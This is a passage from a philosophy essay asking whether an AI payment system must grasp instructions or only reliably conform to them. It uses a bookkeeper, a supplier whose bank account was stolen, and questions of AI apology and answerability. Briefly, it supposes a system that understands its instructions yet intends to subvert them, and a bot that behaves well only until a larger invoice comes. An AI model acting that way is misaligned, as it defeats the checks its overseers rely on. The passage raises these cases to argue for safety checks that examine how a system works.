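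Understanding the words of an instruction doesn't guarantee the right result either. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, Dr. X wants Mary to have her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9, where he thinks she is, and tells the nurse that she should have it in two hours. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago, so the nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. Stone and Stojnić say the nurse can legitimately claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. They use this to show that words can mean something the speaker didn't have in mind. The case also shows that a person can understand an instruction as worded, conform to it and still defeat its purpose.

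Pretending that a system understands its instructions is good enough for instructing it only where the system acts as it would if it did. The hardest cases are those where an instruction's wording and its purpose require different actions.

### A payment that should wait

Suppose the bookkeeper gives the system a second instruction: "Pay every invoice on the day it falls due." Her purpose is to avoid late fees and stay on good terms with suppliers. One morning, before she arrives, a supplier writes that thieves have taken over its bank account and asks customers to hold all payments. Its invoice for 10,000 falls due that day. The system would have to pay to follow her wording but wait to serve her purpose, though she never imagined such a situation.

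The example seems to favour grasp. A clerk who understands why the company pays on time will see that sending money to thieves does not pay the supplier. He doesn't need a rule about stolen accounts, because his understanding also applies to situations nobody listed. A system that has only learned to match past payments has no such guide. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on reasons as well as cases, and their results also seem to favour grasp.

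But it matters what kind of grasp is doing the work. Compare four ways in which the company might handle the payment.

| Who or what handles the payment | Grasps the purpose? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A simple program that pays on the due date | No | The thieves get the money |
| A model that represents the purpose and uses it, but means nothing | No | It holds the payment and asks |
| A model with the same workings that also means something | Yes | It holds the payment and asks |
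| A clerk who is working with the thieves | Yes | The thieves get the money |

The two models behave identically, though only one grasps anything. The dishonest clerk understands the instruction perfectly and could even quote it in his defence. The company is protected by a state that represents the purpose and controls the payment. Such a state would explain good conduct in new cases whether or not meaning came with it.

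A primitivist might reply that systems that mean something are more likely to have such a state. That may be true, but it wouldn't help the bookkeeper much. Her only evidence that the system meant something would be its behaviour and workings, which would already support the same prediction about payments.

This supports the view that reliable conformity is all a safety check needs. The purpose of the check is to find out whether the system will cause harm, and N makes no difference to that. Requiring proof that a system grasps its instructions would exclude every system if nobody could provide the proof. Even if proof were possible, the requirement would not exclude a system that understood its instructions and intended to subvert them.

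The stolen account also shows how much "reliable conformity" has to include. The simple program conforms perfectly to the wording, so it would pass any test based on the wording alone. Testing it against the bookkeeper's intentions is better, but her tests cover only situations that she or someone else has thought of.

Stone and Stojnić argue that developers should judge an existing system's strengths and weaknesses the same way whatever its mechanism. They imagine three bots that produce the same conversation. One has a humanlike mind, perhaps an evil demon's, another stitches together retrieved passages, and the third is an ordinary language model. The argument is good for a conversation that has already taken place, since flattery is no better when it comes from a mind. It is less convincing about what the bots will do next. The demon might behave well only until it handles a larger invoice,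 and the bot that stitches passages together might fail if none of them mentions stolen accounts. A safety check therefore has to examine how a system works as well as what it has done, but it can do so without settling whether the system means anything.

The bookkeeper can also limit the damage that a mistake could do. The supplier's message might itself be false. Suppose that holding the payment then costs a late fee of 50, while paying costs the company 10,000 if the message is true. If p is the probability that the message is true, holding the payment is cheaper on average when

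10,000p > 50(1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above about 0.5 per cent, so even a rather doubtful warning justifies holding the payment and asking. It would not justify sending the money to a new account named in the message, because a thief could easily exploit a system that acted on whatever it inferred her purpose to be.

She could therefore add an instruction to hold any unusual payment and ask her about it. The word "unusual" will also have cases she didn't foresee, and Seo and Thorson observe that applying a rule always involves further rules. But with this instruction most mistakes will do little harm, and she can find out how often they happen without knowing what, if anything, the system means by "unusual".

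### Taking the system's word

Suppose the system pays the thieves anyway. When the bookkeeper complains, it reports that the supplier's message arrived at eight o'clock, apologises, and promises to ask her next time. These statements depend to different degrees on whether the system grasps the instruction.

The bookkeeper can check the time of the message, and if the system's reports are usually accurate, she has reason to believe this one before she checks. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model's outputs are not assertions, they are not testimony either. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes the products of testimony, which a language model inherits from its training text, from the standing of someone who testifies. No speaker takes responsibility for what the model outputs, so the bookkeeper has to trust the report as she would a thermometer reading,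 because of its record. The loss is small for routine reports but greater when she has no record to go on. A clerk's assurance would count for something even then, because he would be answerable if it were false.

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz accept for the sake of argument that people can learn from a chatbot by pretending that it makes assertions, because the pretence directs their attention to the world, as talk of the Italian boot does. Pretence is a poorer substitute for an apology, which is something the speaker does. Pretending that a chatbot has apologised means imagining that it has regrets and intentions, and this normally reveals nothing about anything else. They conclude that even an elaborate apology from a chatbot is no more than a rote one, like a bank's recorded message to callers on hold.

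Their argument extends in part to the promise. Magnus and colleagues allow that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors in future. If the system usually does ask after outputting such a promise, the bookkeeper can treat the words as a forecast, which may be enough for planning her week. But a promise also gives her a claim on whoever made it, and breaking it wrongs her. On hypothesis N, nobody has made her a promise, so she has no such claim on the system, however accurate the forecast.

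*Denotation Without Answerability*, by the blogger anotherpanacea, discusses a lawyer named Lee whose brief cited a case that a language model had invented. Lee was answerable because she had a duty to find and read the case and could lose her licence for neglecting such duties, whereas the model had no licence to lose. Nobody had to decide whether the model understood what a legal case is before holding Lee responsible.

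The supplier will likewise expect its 10,000 from the company, not the software. Proof that the system had grasped the instruction would not by itself change this, since the system has no money to repay anyone. It might make it reasonable to blame the system, because people normally blame someone for disregarding an instruction only if that person understood it. Without such proof, the company must make a person who understands the instruction answerable for how the system carries it out. That person cannot escape blame by saying the system misunderstood, because on hypothesis N it did not understand the instruction at all, even wrongly.
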